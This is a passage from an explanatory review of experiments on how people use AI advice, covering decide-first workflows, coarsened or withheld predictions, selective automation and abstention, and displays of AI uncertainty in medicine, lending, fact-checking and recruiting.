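Researchers measure how strongly people anchor on their own answer with the *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. A pathologist who first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 46% has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If the two estimates are independent and equally good, she should usually move halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. According to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, people typically give advice a weight of only about 0.3, although family doctors in one study of cancer risk gave an AI's advice a weight of 0.54.

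Rosbach and colleagues also asked 28 pathology experts to make this kind of estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts' final figures reflected their own earlier estimates slightly more than the AI's, and time pressure increased the AI's influence. The researchers estimated that wrong advice overturned correct first judgments at a rate of about 7%. Everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, so practice may have affected the results. After two weeks, few experts would have remembered a first answer to defend, so their final estimates stayed close to their first mostly because they saw the same image the same way twice. On a decide-first screen, people are also reluctant to change an answer they have just written down.

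That reluctance varies a great deal. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists reconsidered difficult hormone-related cases after reading an AI's analysis. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI suggested a different one, they corrected it 35% to 47% of the time. The radiologists' rate was far lower, at 5%, but the two are not quite comparable because the radiologists' figure also includes disagreements in which they were right to keep their own answer.

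### When each order is better

Whether anchoring on the doctor's own first judgment does more harm than anchoring on the AI's advice depends on who is more often right. In an invented example, a doctor working alone is right in about 80% of yes-or-no cases, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If she decides first, she ends up with the AI's answer in 40% of the cases where only the AI is right and in 10% of those where only she is right. If she sees the advice first, she ends up with the AI's answer in 80% and 50% of these cases, respectively.

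| | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 80% | AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right, per 100 cases | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Only the doctor is right | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Team accuracy, decide-first | 83.2% | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| Team accuracy, advice-first | 79.2% | 84.8% | 90.4% |

Seeing the advice first moves the doctor 40 points closer to the AI in both kinds of disagreement, so it helps when the AI is more accurate than she is and hurts when it is less accurate. A decide-first rule therefore works worst with a very good AI, which is also when employers worry most that staff will stop thinking.

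This changes if judging first also makes the doctor better at telling good advice from bad, as the think-aloud experiment found. Suppose she accepts 60% of the corrections she needs and still only 10% of the AI's mistakes, while a doctor who sees the advice first accepts 80% of the corrections and 60% of the mistakes. Seeing the advice first is then better only if the AI is right more than about 91% of the time. So the case for asking doctors first depends on improving their judgment of the advice, because making them more independent helps on its own only when the AI is worse than they are.

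The clinical results fit this reasonably well. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 scored 12 to 15 points more than the unaided doctors, and the estimates leaned towards showing its advice first. Language models have become much better since those sessions in the winter of 2024–25, which should strengthen that tendency on similar cases. But the comparison also depends on the doctor. On Huang and colleagues' 82 cases, the AI's first choice was right 57% of the time, compared with 23% for residents, 35% for junior specialists and 66% for the one senior specialist. By the simple rule in the table, the senior specialist should judge first and the residents should see the advice at once.

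A hospital might hesitate to adopt that policy because wrong suggestions mislead inexperienced readers most. These readers would make fewer errors overall, but they would catch very few of the AI's errors.

### Did the doctors take their first answers seriously?

The doctors in these experiments mostly made a serious first attempt, although the formal models predict that someone who expects good advice will enter a token answer and wait. The veterinary radiologists could easily have clicked straight through to the AI, because their form had every finding preset to "no". But their final answers included about 83% of the findings actually present, and they added only 47 findings of any kind after seeing the AI, so they must have recorded at least three-quarters of those present beforehand.

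The physicians in the language-model trial also seem to have made a proper attempt at their first answers, which averaged 75%. In an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and others, which used the same cases and scoring, doctors without AI had a median score of 74%. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, but it shows no sign that expecting the AI's help made anyone try less.

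Professional pride and habit could explain this, and so could being in a study. The physicians received $100 or $199 for a supervised session, and the facilitator told them to put quality before quantity. Routine work involves more cases and less supervision, but also real patients. Fogliato and colleagues point out that some of the radiologists in their study may pay more attention in their daily work, because no animal's treatment depended on the experiment.

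A doctor can answer sincerely but too quickly. When Huang and colleagues timed doctors working alone, the senior specialist spent about 446 seconds on each case, the junior specialists 378 and the residents 254. The specialists spent longer on harder cases, but the residents did not reliably do so. Asking residents to judge first gives them a chance to think for longer, which they may not know they need.

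None of these experiments included a deliberately weaker AI for comparison. Other professions are considering the rule on still less evidence. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose that accountants record their own estimate before seeing a language model's output, then check the output's sources and document their own conclusion. They leave open whether the first estimate helps, since an early mistake by the accountant can also bias the conclusion, and they warn that compulsory checks may become a formality. They have not yet tested whether the procedure improves accountants' judgments.

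## Experiments that withhold or coarsen the AI's prediction

In the experiments with doctors, everyone who worked with an AI eventually saw all of its advice. An employer can also withhold some of the advice or make it less precise. The AI is just as capable, but to the person receiving the advice, it is much like a weaker AI.

Suppose an AI gives half of a recruiter's candidates a 70% chance of being good and the other half an 88% chance. If her employer tells her only that each candidate has a 79% chance, she has the same information she would get from a cruder AI that couldn't tell the two groups apart. In both cases, the employer hopes she will make up for the missing information by working harder.

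Hiding some of an AI's advice is more flexible than using a weaker AI. The employer can coarsen the predictions for some cases and show them in full for others, and can still use the full predictions to decide which cases the recruiter needs to see at all. An employer can achieve anything that a cruder AI of this kind achieves by coarsening the better AI's predictions, so if no kind of coarsening helps, a weaker AI won't help either.

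### When blurring can help

Agarwal and colleagues worked out when blurring can improve decisions. They start from a curve, V(x), the probability that a person decides a yes-or-no case correctly after learning that the AI puts the chance of "yes" at x. They assume that the AI is *calibrated*, so that 70% of the cases it rates at 0.7 are a yes. They also assume that the person's accuracy depends only on x, so the wording of the message doesn't matter and a 0.79 that the employer made by averaging has the same effect as a 0.79 straight from the AI.

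If the ratings x₁ and x₂ are equally common, showing each one as it occurs gives an average accuracy of ½V(x₁) + ½V(x₂), while showing only their average gives V(½x₁ + ½x₂). Showing each rating is at least as good if the midpoint of the straight line between the points at x₁ and x₂ lies on or above the curve V. A curve is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points lies on or above it. When V is convex, blurring the ratings cannot raise accuracy.

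A convex V is high at both ends, where the AI is nearly certain, and lowest somewhere in the middle, where the AI gives the person little help. The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model has a very different curve. At the effort cost of 0.2 used earlier, checking keeps her curve flat at 100% for ratings between 0.2 and 0.8. Just outside that range it drops to 80%, then climbs back to 100% as the AI approaches certainty.

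Blurring the ratings can make this recruiter more accurate. If she sees ratings of 0.7 and 0.88, she checks the first group and accepts the second without reading, so she is right 94% of the time on average. If she sees the average, 0.79, for everyone, she checks everyone and makes no mistakes. But ratings of 0.75 and 0.95 average 0.85, and at 0.85 she checks nobody, so blurring lowers her accuracy from 97.5% to 85%. The employer has to know fairly precisely at what rating she stops checking, as it would when choosing how far to weaken an AI.

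The employer can also use V to decide when to leave the person out. An AI that decides alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Selective automation improves accuracy where V(x) is lower than that probability. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its decision. Automating a case therefore raises accuracy only if people use the AI's advice badly.

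### Checking facts under five arrangements

To measure V, Agarwal and colleagues paid 1,501 Americans on the online platform Prolific to judge whether statements about the contents of Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements from a set in which 65% were true. GPT-4o, working without internet access, supplied a probability that each statement was true, and participants could search the web before giving their own. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their probabilities. They saw the right answer after each statement.

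People were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have scored alone, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's rating was 0.5, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying the AI. V was approximately convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity (p = 0.96).

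People were correct about 64% of the time when the rating was 0.57, 69% when it was 0.69, and 79% when it was 0.81. If the employer blurred the ratings by showing 0.69 for an equal mix of statements rated 0.57 and 0.81, people's accuracy on those statements would fall from about 71.5% to 69%.

Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict team accuracy under five arrangements. They then tested the predictions on 2,000 new people, who each judged eight statements under every arrangement. The times in the table are averages over all statements, with statements the AI decided alone counted as zero.

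| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its rating on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people get no advice on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact rating | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three coarse ratings | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
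| People decide everything without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

The predictions were close, although unaided people did somewhat better than the curve implied. This is probably because statements the AI is confident about are also a little easier for people, which the simple version of the theory leaves out. The three coarse ratings (24%, 57% and 81%) worked as well as exact ones because the curve consists of three nearly straight stretches, and averaging within a straight stretch loses nothing.

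Selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about, did best. Showing people its rating on the other cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44). A rating near 0.5 contains little information, so it can't improve a person's answer much, whether they see it before or after judging. On the confident cases, people lost accuracy by overruling the AI too often, and asking for their judgment first would probably have encouraged them to overrule it.

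The best possible formula for combining people's probabilities with the AI's would have reached only 75.3% accuracy, about two points more than people achieved when they saw every rating. Changing the timing or presentation of the advice could therefore have improved accuracy very little on this task. Under the best arrangement, people added 1.6 points to the AI's accuracy, and each additional correct answer took roughly 21 minutes of human work.

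### How much effort the advice displaced

In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on statements rated 1 than on those rated 0.5. This difference probably overstates how much the AI crowded out effort, because the confident ratings went to easier statements. The second stage gives a better comparison, since people judged similar statements with and without advice. With the AI's rating, they took 44.6 seconds instead of 48.3 (8% less) and clicked on a web search link for 37% of statements instead of 42%. They spent about seven seconds less on statements rated above 0.75 but only one second less on those between 0.25 and 0.75, so they mostly reduced their effort where the AI could best replace it.

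The lost effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical model to separate what people found out for themselves from what the AI told them. They estimate that the AI's advice made people's own information only 0.1 points less accurate overall. The one noticeable loss was 2.7 points on statements the AI rated below 0.25, but these were rare, and people could still rely on the AI's rating.

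People were too confident in their own information. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. According to the model, correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have added only 0.1. Giving overconfident people a weaker AI would take away good information without making them less sure of themselves.

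This is strong evidence against blurring for this task, but I think it is weaker evidence about a permanent job. The first stage took a typical participant 44 minutes, and in the second stage the instructions introduced a supposedly new AI every eight statements, so people had little time to develop a habit of skimming. The theory also assumes that effort on a case depends only on the rating for that case. A recruiter who has worked with an excellent AI for a year may skim even the candidates it rates at 0.5. Her whole curve would then fall as the AI improved, and a curve measured with an earlier AI would be too high. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who worked faster with the better of his two imperfect AIs, may have been reacting to its overall reputation in this way.

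### What a stronger AI leaves for people to do

If people's curve stays the same, it can predict how they would do with any new AI. Agarwal and colleagues took 5,000 of the statements and replaced GPT-4o's ratings with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026 that could search the web. The table compares the two. (The figures for GPT-4o differ slightly from those above because they cover only these 5,000 statements.)

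| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the exact rating | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation, with the rating shown on the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

These figures give no reason to prefer a weaker AI. The better AI would raise people's accuracy by about nine points even if they made every decision, despite any reduction in their effort on individual cases. But it also makes the human contribution very small. Under the best policy, people would still decide about one statement in seven, but they would add less than half a point to Sol's accuracy alone, because on most of those statements they are only slightly more accurate than Sol. Giving people the final say on everything helped a little with GPT-4o, but with Sol it would lower accuracy by more than three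 points.

Nobody has tested these predictions on people working with Sol. If people knew how good it was, they might follow it more readily, and the loss from giving them the final say would shrink. Sol's score may also understate its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues could only ask it to state a probability, which it tended to round, and getting GPT-4o's ratings this way lowered its accuracy from 73.3% to 67.5%. They also checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes by hand and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

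### Loan specialists who did better with less

Coarse signals are already common at work. American mortgage lenders, for instance, use software that sorts applications into categories such as "Approve" and "Refer". Such signals did no harm in the fact-checking experiment, and Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) found a case in *Calibrated Coarsening* where a coarse signal was clearly better than an exact one.

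They asked 149 American loan specialists, who had 12 years' experience on average, to approve or deny real past applications. The researchers knew which applicants had repaid on time, and specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision. After ten practice cases, each specialist made ten decisions without AI and ten with the AI's exact probability of repayment. For another thirty, they saw only a yes-or-no message on whether that probability was above a threshold, which was 30%, 50% or 70% for ten decisions each.

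| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

Specialists with the 50% threshold were four percentage points more accurate than those with the exact probability. After adjusting for which applications they received, the advantage was about three points and still statistically significant. The other two thresholds did no better than the exact probability, so a coarser prediction did not help by itself. Specialists with the 70% threshold were barely more accurate than if they had approved every applicant, which would have been right 66% of the time.

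Specialists decided about 7% faster with the successful message than with the exact probability, so it didn't make them work harder. "Above 50%" was in effect a recommendation to approve, because both kinds of mistake counted equally against them. Following it was also the best they could do, since the AI had everything they saw in the application and more, and their own reading added nothing to its prediction. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time. So the message helped by making people follow the AI more often, whereas a deliberately weaker AI is meant to make them rely on it less.

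In an invented example, a specialist has a poor impression of some applicants and will approve them only if the AI puts their probability of repayment at 70% or more. Half have a probability of 60% and half 90%. If she sees the exact figures, she denies the first group and is right 40% of the time, and approves the second and is right 90% of the time, for an average of 65%. If she learns only that all of them are above 50%, and knows from experience that such applicants repay 75% of the time, she approves them all and is right 75% of the time. She accepts the borderline applicants because they are grouped with strong ones. In the terms of the earlier theory, her V is not convex, but because of stubbornness rather than lost effort.

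An employer could also exaggerate the AI's ratings, but any gain in accuracy might disappear once people learned what the ratings really meant. A coarse message avoids this problem because it is true. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of having the fact-checking AI report certainty whenever its rating was at least 0.75 or at most 0.32, and overstate many ratings in between. Accuracy would rise from 73.5% with the AI's actual ratings to 74.7% if people took the inflated ones at face value, but would settle at 73.3% once they learned what those ratings meant.

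### Why the two experiments disagree

The fact-checkers knew things from searching the web, which their AI couldn't do. Persuading them to agree with it more often would have wasted some of what they found. The loan specialists had nothing to add, so their disagreements with the AI's recommendation were, on average, mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues' data support this explanation. The policy that would make fact-checkers agree with the AI as often as possible, regardless of accuracy, was a yes-or-no signal that switches at about 0.52, almost the same as the one that worked for loans.

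An employer should therefore prefer exact ratings if its staff have useful information of their own, and a plain recommendation if they don't but must still decide. If the AI is allowed to decide alone, letting it do so is better than either option in cases like these loans, since even the best message left specialists eight points below the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong designed their method for employers who can't let the AI decide alone. A mortgage lender in the United States, for example, can remain liable for a loan that breaks the rules even if the software recommended approving it.

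The loan experiment also included a small test of asking first. In about nine cases out of ten, specialists saw the application before the AI's signal; in the rest, they saw the signal first. Also in about nine cases out of ten, they gave a probability of repayment before seeing the second piece of information; in the rest, they gave one only at the end. Neither change had a systematic effect on their decisions, but with only a tenth of cases on one side of each comparison, the experiment could have missed a difference of three or four points. Still, most of the benefit of the coarse message must have come from cases in which specialists had already given a probability. Asking first can thus be combined with a coarse message, and a plain recommendation may partly offset people's reluctance to abandon a first answer.

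Many specialists also preferred less information. When they could choose their advice at the end, 69 of the 149 wanted the exact probability, 45 wanted a yes-or-no message and 35 wanted no AI. But they did not necessarily choose the most useful message. Many set their preferred threshold above 50%, in the direction that had failed in the experiment.

In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, withholding the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate on some cases. The researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave each source of information, with 1 as the correct weight for independent evidence. The radiologists gave 0.87 to their own reading and only 0.26 to the AI. By the same measure, the fact-checkers gave 1.6 to their own information and 0.8 to the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust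 outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to help.

Distrust alone cannot explain why hiding the prediction helped. A radiologist who gives good independent advice a quarter of the weight it deserves will change her mind too rarely, but she will usually be right when she does. The advice becomes harmful if she double-counts evidence that she and the AI share, such as a shadow on an X-ray. Withholding the prediction prevents this, but so would telling her what the prediction is based on, and she would then keep the rest of the AI's information.

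### When the AI abstains

The designs described so far always give the person some information about the case, even if only an average. In *selective prediction*, the AI shows its prediction in most cases but abstains where it might mislead, leaving the person to decide alone. Designers usually evaluate this by simulation. They take decisions people made without any AI and assume that people would decide the same way after being told that the AI has abstained.

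*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), by Bondi and colleagues, tested this assumption using data from wildlife conservation. The experiments varied whether people were told the AI's prediction and whether they were told that it had deferred to them. These messages significantly changed people's accuracy, so a simulation that leaves them out can give a wrong estimate of how well the human and the AI will do together.

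Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias*, studied the same question with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read about real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient may have any combination of these, and each needs its own treatment. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's scores for all three conditions. The other 134 saw only some of the scores, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of any that were missing.

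On the conditions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Seeing the AI's wrong scores reduced this to 50%. Hiding those scores recovered part of the loss, but clinicians then withheld treatment from significantly more patients who needed it than when they worked without AI. The increase was largest among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more dangerous mistake in this condition.

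The clinicians should not have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient was well, because before continuing they had to tick a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They may still have felt that a serious problem would have produced a score, or the scores they could see may have drawn their attention. If the AI rates heart failure as likely and gives no score for pneumonia, heart failure may seem to explain everything, and the patient goes without antibiotics.

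The fact-checking experiment handled missing advice differently. Under selective automation without advice, every statement that reached a person carried the same rating, 57%, which was the share of those statements that were true. People therefore knew how likely a statement was to be true, and they performed about as well as the curve predicted. A hospital could similarly tell clinicians how often patients have pneumonia when the AI abstains on it. That would give clinicians a base rate to reason from, but whether it would prevent undertreatment is untested.

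Abstention would also be less precise in a real hospital. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, so they hid every wrong one, and only about 11% of the hidden scores were correct. A hospital would have to rely on the AI's confidence instead. If it hid predictions that were 60% likely to be right, most of the hidden predictions would be correct, and clinicians would see the abstention message, which seems to make them undertreat, far more often than the AI was wrong.

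## Experiments that show the AI's uncertainty selectively

Instead of hiding doubtful predictions, a hospital can show them with a warning, so that the clinician knows which cases most need her attention.

### What a useful warning requires

The AI's stated confidence must be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right, and it must also be lower when the AI is wrong than when it is right. An AI that gets 90 of 100 cases right and reports 90% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a recruiter decide which cases to check.

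Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 100 cases and flags 20 cases as uncertain. The recruiter recognises every error in the cases she checks. Without flags, she would check a random half of the cases. With flags, she checks all 20 flagged cases but only a tenth of the other 80.

| | No flags | Flags cover 8 of the 10 errors | Flags cover 2 of the 10 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases checked | 50 | 28 | 28 |
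| Flagged errors caught | – | 8 | 2 |
| Unflagged errors caught | 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

If the flags cover eight errors, she catches more errors with little more than half the work. If they cover only two, she misses more errors than she would without flags, because she checks fewer of the unflagged cases. If she still checked half of those cases, she would catch four of the eight errors there instead of 0.8. At her actual rate of checking, flags have to cover at least five of the ten errors to be better than no flags.

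A *confident error* is a mistake the AI makes with high confidence, so it carries no flag. When the flags cover eight errors, the AI is right on 97.5% of the unflagged cases, and the recruiter can reasonably check those less closely. When they cover only two, the AI is right on 90% of both flagged and unflagged cases, so a missing flag gives her false reassurance.

### How well AI systems flag their own errors

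Researchers often measure this with a score called AUROC, which is the chance that the AI was less confident in a randomly chosen error than in a randomly chosen correct answer, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the invented example, the flags score 0.83 when they cover eight errors and 0.5 when they cover two.

Real systems often fall between these values. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) reports 0.74 for a medical model that looks for eight findings. The score rose to 0.77 with a second signal, which measures how much the prediction varies when parts of the model are randomly switched off.

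In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out. The language model GPT-4.1 chose correctly 53% of the time, but its raw probabilities gave an average confidence of 97%. Rescaling the probabilities lowered average confidence to 53%, matching the model's accuracy, but made them no better at separating correct choices from errors (the AUROC stayed at about 0.62).

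When other pieces closely resembled the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, yet the models' reported uncertainty barely changed. The models often assigned high confidence to a lookalike instead of dividing their confidence among the similar pieces. A warning based on reported uncertainty would miss many of these mistakes.

### Four ways to show doubt

An interface can show the AI's confidence on every case or only when it is low. A confidence figure on every case reveals small differences, but people have to read and interpret it each time. A warning on only the low-confidence cases is easier to notice but doesn't show how the other cases differ. Buçinca and colleagues counted this kind of warning as a plain design, not as cognitive forcing.

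A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers that usually gets longer as the AI becomes less sure. It gives people alternatives to consider, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that it doesn't show which answers are more credible.

Language models can also hedge in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested such hedges on 404 people and concluded that hedging may reduce overreliance but that the exact wording matters. "I'm not sure, but…" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* offers several first-person hedges and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

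### A first answer followed by the AI's confidence

The decide-first workflow and an uncertainty display could support each other, since a person who has already answered can weigh her answer against the AI's confidence. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested this combination with 50 people who had no training in skin cancer diagnosis. Participants looked at 15 images of skin lesions, decided whether each showed cancer and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer.

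One group saw no AI confidence, a second saw the AI's raw confidence as a percentage, and a third saw a calibrated percentage. The fourth read a sentence such as "In 100 samples like this, AI would predict 72 to be benign", with 51 of those 72 actually benign. The sentence is odd, because an AI that is 72% sure a lesion is benign would call all 100 such lesions benign and be right about 72 of them. The success rate it gives is still roughly right, since 51 out of 72 is 71%.

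People were right 53% of the time at first and 67% after the advice, compared with 80% for the AI alone. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with them, 44% of those who saw no confidence level switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who saw the raw percentage, 61% of those who saw the calibrated one and 57% of those who saw the sentence. Each of these four rates comes from only about 20 disagreements, which is too few to show whether the displays did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

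Only the sentence made people switch more often when the AI was more confident. A confidence display should have this effect, but it doesn't help when the AI is confident but wrong. Across all groups, people switched in 53% of disagreements, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

The AI's three errors show why:

| AI's answer | AI's raw confidence | People right at first | People right after the advice |
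|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 94% | 86% | 46% |
| Called a benign lesion cancer | 82% | 74% | 32% |
| Called a benign lesion cancer | 64% | 12% | 4% |

A warning on every image where the AI's confidence was below 80% would have flagged only the last of these errors, along with two correct answers. Most people had made the same mistake on that image, so a warning would probably have helped few of them. On the two errors where the AI was confident, most people had first answered correctly, but many then switched to the wrong answer. The study measured switching and people's confidence but not their effort, so it doesn't show how carefully they looked at the images.

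### Lists of possible answers

*Conformal prediction* makes prediction sets with a known error rate. The developer chooses how often the set may leave out the right answer, say one time in twelve. She then uses a sample of cases with known answers to work out how high a probability the AI must assign to an answer for it to be included. The error rate holds on average over similar cases, but the set may leave out the right answer much more often for a particular kind of case.

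*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 people. Each person either recognised objects in photographs shown for a fifth of a second, identified the emotion in Reddit comments, or classified names in sentences from Wikipedia. Some had no help, some saw the AI's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal list, which included the right answer about as often but varied in length.

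On every task, people with the varying lists were more accurate than those with three answers. On emotions, for example, they were right 59% of the time, compared with 55% (p = 0.02). Cresswell and colleagues found no consistent change in response time. People classified names faster with the varying lists, but their speed did not reliably differ on the other two tasks.

The varying lists helped most when they contained a single answer, so they seem to have worked mainly by showing people when to follow the AI rather than by getting them to think harder about difficult cases. When the AI is confident but wrong, the list shows one wrong answer and no alternative, which makes the error especially hard to catch. The AI's best answer alone would have been right on 67% of the emotions, and it was more accurate than people with lists on two of the three tasks. No group saw only that answer, so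 the trial can't show whether a list is better than ordinary advice.

Even when an AI is rightly unsure, showing people its alternative answers may not be enough to help them avoid its mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, including 76 that it got wrong. Showing people the AI's two leading answers made them more accurate on the questions it got right but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the ones it got wrong.

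### Hedges on some answers but not others

Poelitz and colleagues came closest to testing selective uncertainty. They showed 210 people recorded moves from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece in only about 36% of these moves. Most participants couldn't see the board and had to rely on the model's message.

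For one group, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the model's errors and none of its correct moves. For another, they added hedges wherever the model's reported uncertainty was high. Both groups also read a precise description of the piece the model had chosen. The last column of the table is an estimate from the other figures. It counts a move as handled well if people accepted it when it was right or didn't accept it when it was wrong.

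| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Moves handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| Message with description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, hedges placed using the correct answers | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, hedges placed using the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |

Well-placed hedges were clearly useful, but no employer can place them this way, because anyone who knew which answers were wrong could correct those answers. The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were little better than random. Of the moves they flagged, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. They also made people doubt good moves. People accepted 49% of the correct moves that were flagged, compared with 87% when they saw the same moves without hedges.

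The experiment gives only weak evidence that flags make people careless about confident errors. With hedges based on the model's uncertainty, people accepted 62% of the unflagged errors, compared with 56% without hedges, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the well-placed hedges, acceptance of unflagged errors fell from 51% to 37%. Perhaps hedges on moves that already looked wrong made people warier of the model in general.

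Participants reported only what they would do, so the experiment didn't measure effort. Asking for an explanation took one click, whereas rereading a résumé takes minutes. The model was also wrong much more often than most employers would tolerate. With a more accurate model, unnecessary warnings on good answers would be a relatively bigger drawback.

### Whether people check more

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured effort by logging whether participants followed the links in an AI's answer or searched the web before deciding. In the study, 192 Americans without medical jobs considered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from the language model GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong.

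One group did not see the AI's uncertainty. The other groups always saw it, either as a single score for the whole answer, as a score for each step of the reasoning, or as shading on individual words. None of these displays reliably changed accuracy or the time people took. People agreed with 52% of the AI's wrong answers without a display, 55% with a single score, 52% with scores for each step and 57% with shaded words.

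Showing a score for each step reduced web searches from 34% of questions to 25%. People who saw the scores searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong, the same as the overall rate without a display, but on only 16% of those it got right. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores as a substitute for checking, but they may have skipped searches mostly when the AI was right, which is what a good display should achieve. They also followed fewer links, although the paper's figures for this are inconsistent. The extra searching on wrong answers didn't make people more accurate, perhaps because the questions were too hard for them.

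Directing people's effort works better when they can make only a few checks and have good guidance on where to make them. *U-Lens* (2026) tested a tool that helps people manage uncertainty in long answers from language models. Each participant made five checks. On average, they used 0.13 of these on error-free text with the tool, compared with 1.75 with the comparison interface. The tool also improved their handover notes but did little for their reasoning about each passage.

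Medical studies suggest that showing an AI's uncertainty can either increase or reduce the effort people spend. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, low AI confidence made people agree with the AI less and take longer to make a diagnosis. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's markings on spinal scans faster when they saw its uncertainty, taking 38.6 seconds instead of 45.2. They also trusted the AI more. The time saved is welcome if the physicians skipped only what was safe to skip, but measurements of speed and trust can't show whether they did.

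### Compared with a weaker AI

Showing uncertainty selectively keeps all the AI's information, while a weaker AI loses some of it. But selective flags give people no reason to check errors the AI is confident about. Suppose the recruiter in the example with 10 errors needs five minutes to read each résumé. Without flags, she finds one error every 50 minutes on average. If the flags cover eight errors, she finds one every 12 or 13 minutes among the flagged résumés, but only one every 200 minutes among the rest. Good flags therefore increase effort crowd-out on the cases where the AI is confident.

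If a weaker AI is wrong on 25 of the 100 résumés and doesn't show its confidence, the recruiter encounters an error every 20 minutes, whichever résumés she reads. She then has a reason to read all of them, and may catch some errors that the stronger AI would have made with full confidence. But she also has to deal with 15 more errors, whereas good flags would have left only two of the stronger AI's errors unmarked. The weaker AI is therefore hard to justify if the flags are good. It is easier to justify when most of the stronger AI's errors are confident ones and the recruiter can recognise them.

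An employer could instead put Yin and colleagues' planted errors among the unflagged cases, so that the recruiter has a reason to keep reading where a strong AI is confident.

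## Combining independent human and AI judgments without showing advice

Warnings, confidence figures and asking people to answer first all leave them to decide when to follow the AI, which people do poorly. An employer can remove that decision by using the strictest decide-first design, in which the person records a judgment without ever seeing the AI's answer, and a fixed rule combines the two.

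### Why the rule needs a second person

Combining the two judgments is hard when they disagree. Suppose a recruiter judges 75% of candidates correctly and the AI 85%. A rule based only on these two figures does best by always using the AI's judgment, so the recruiter's has no effect. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a mathematical result that rules based only on overall accuracy generally cannot beat both the person and the AI.

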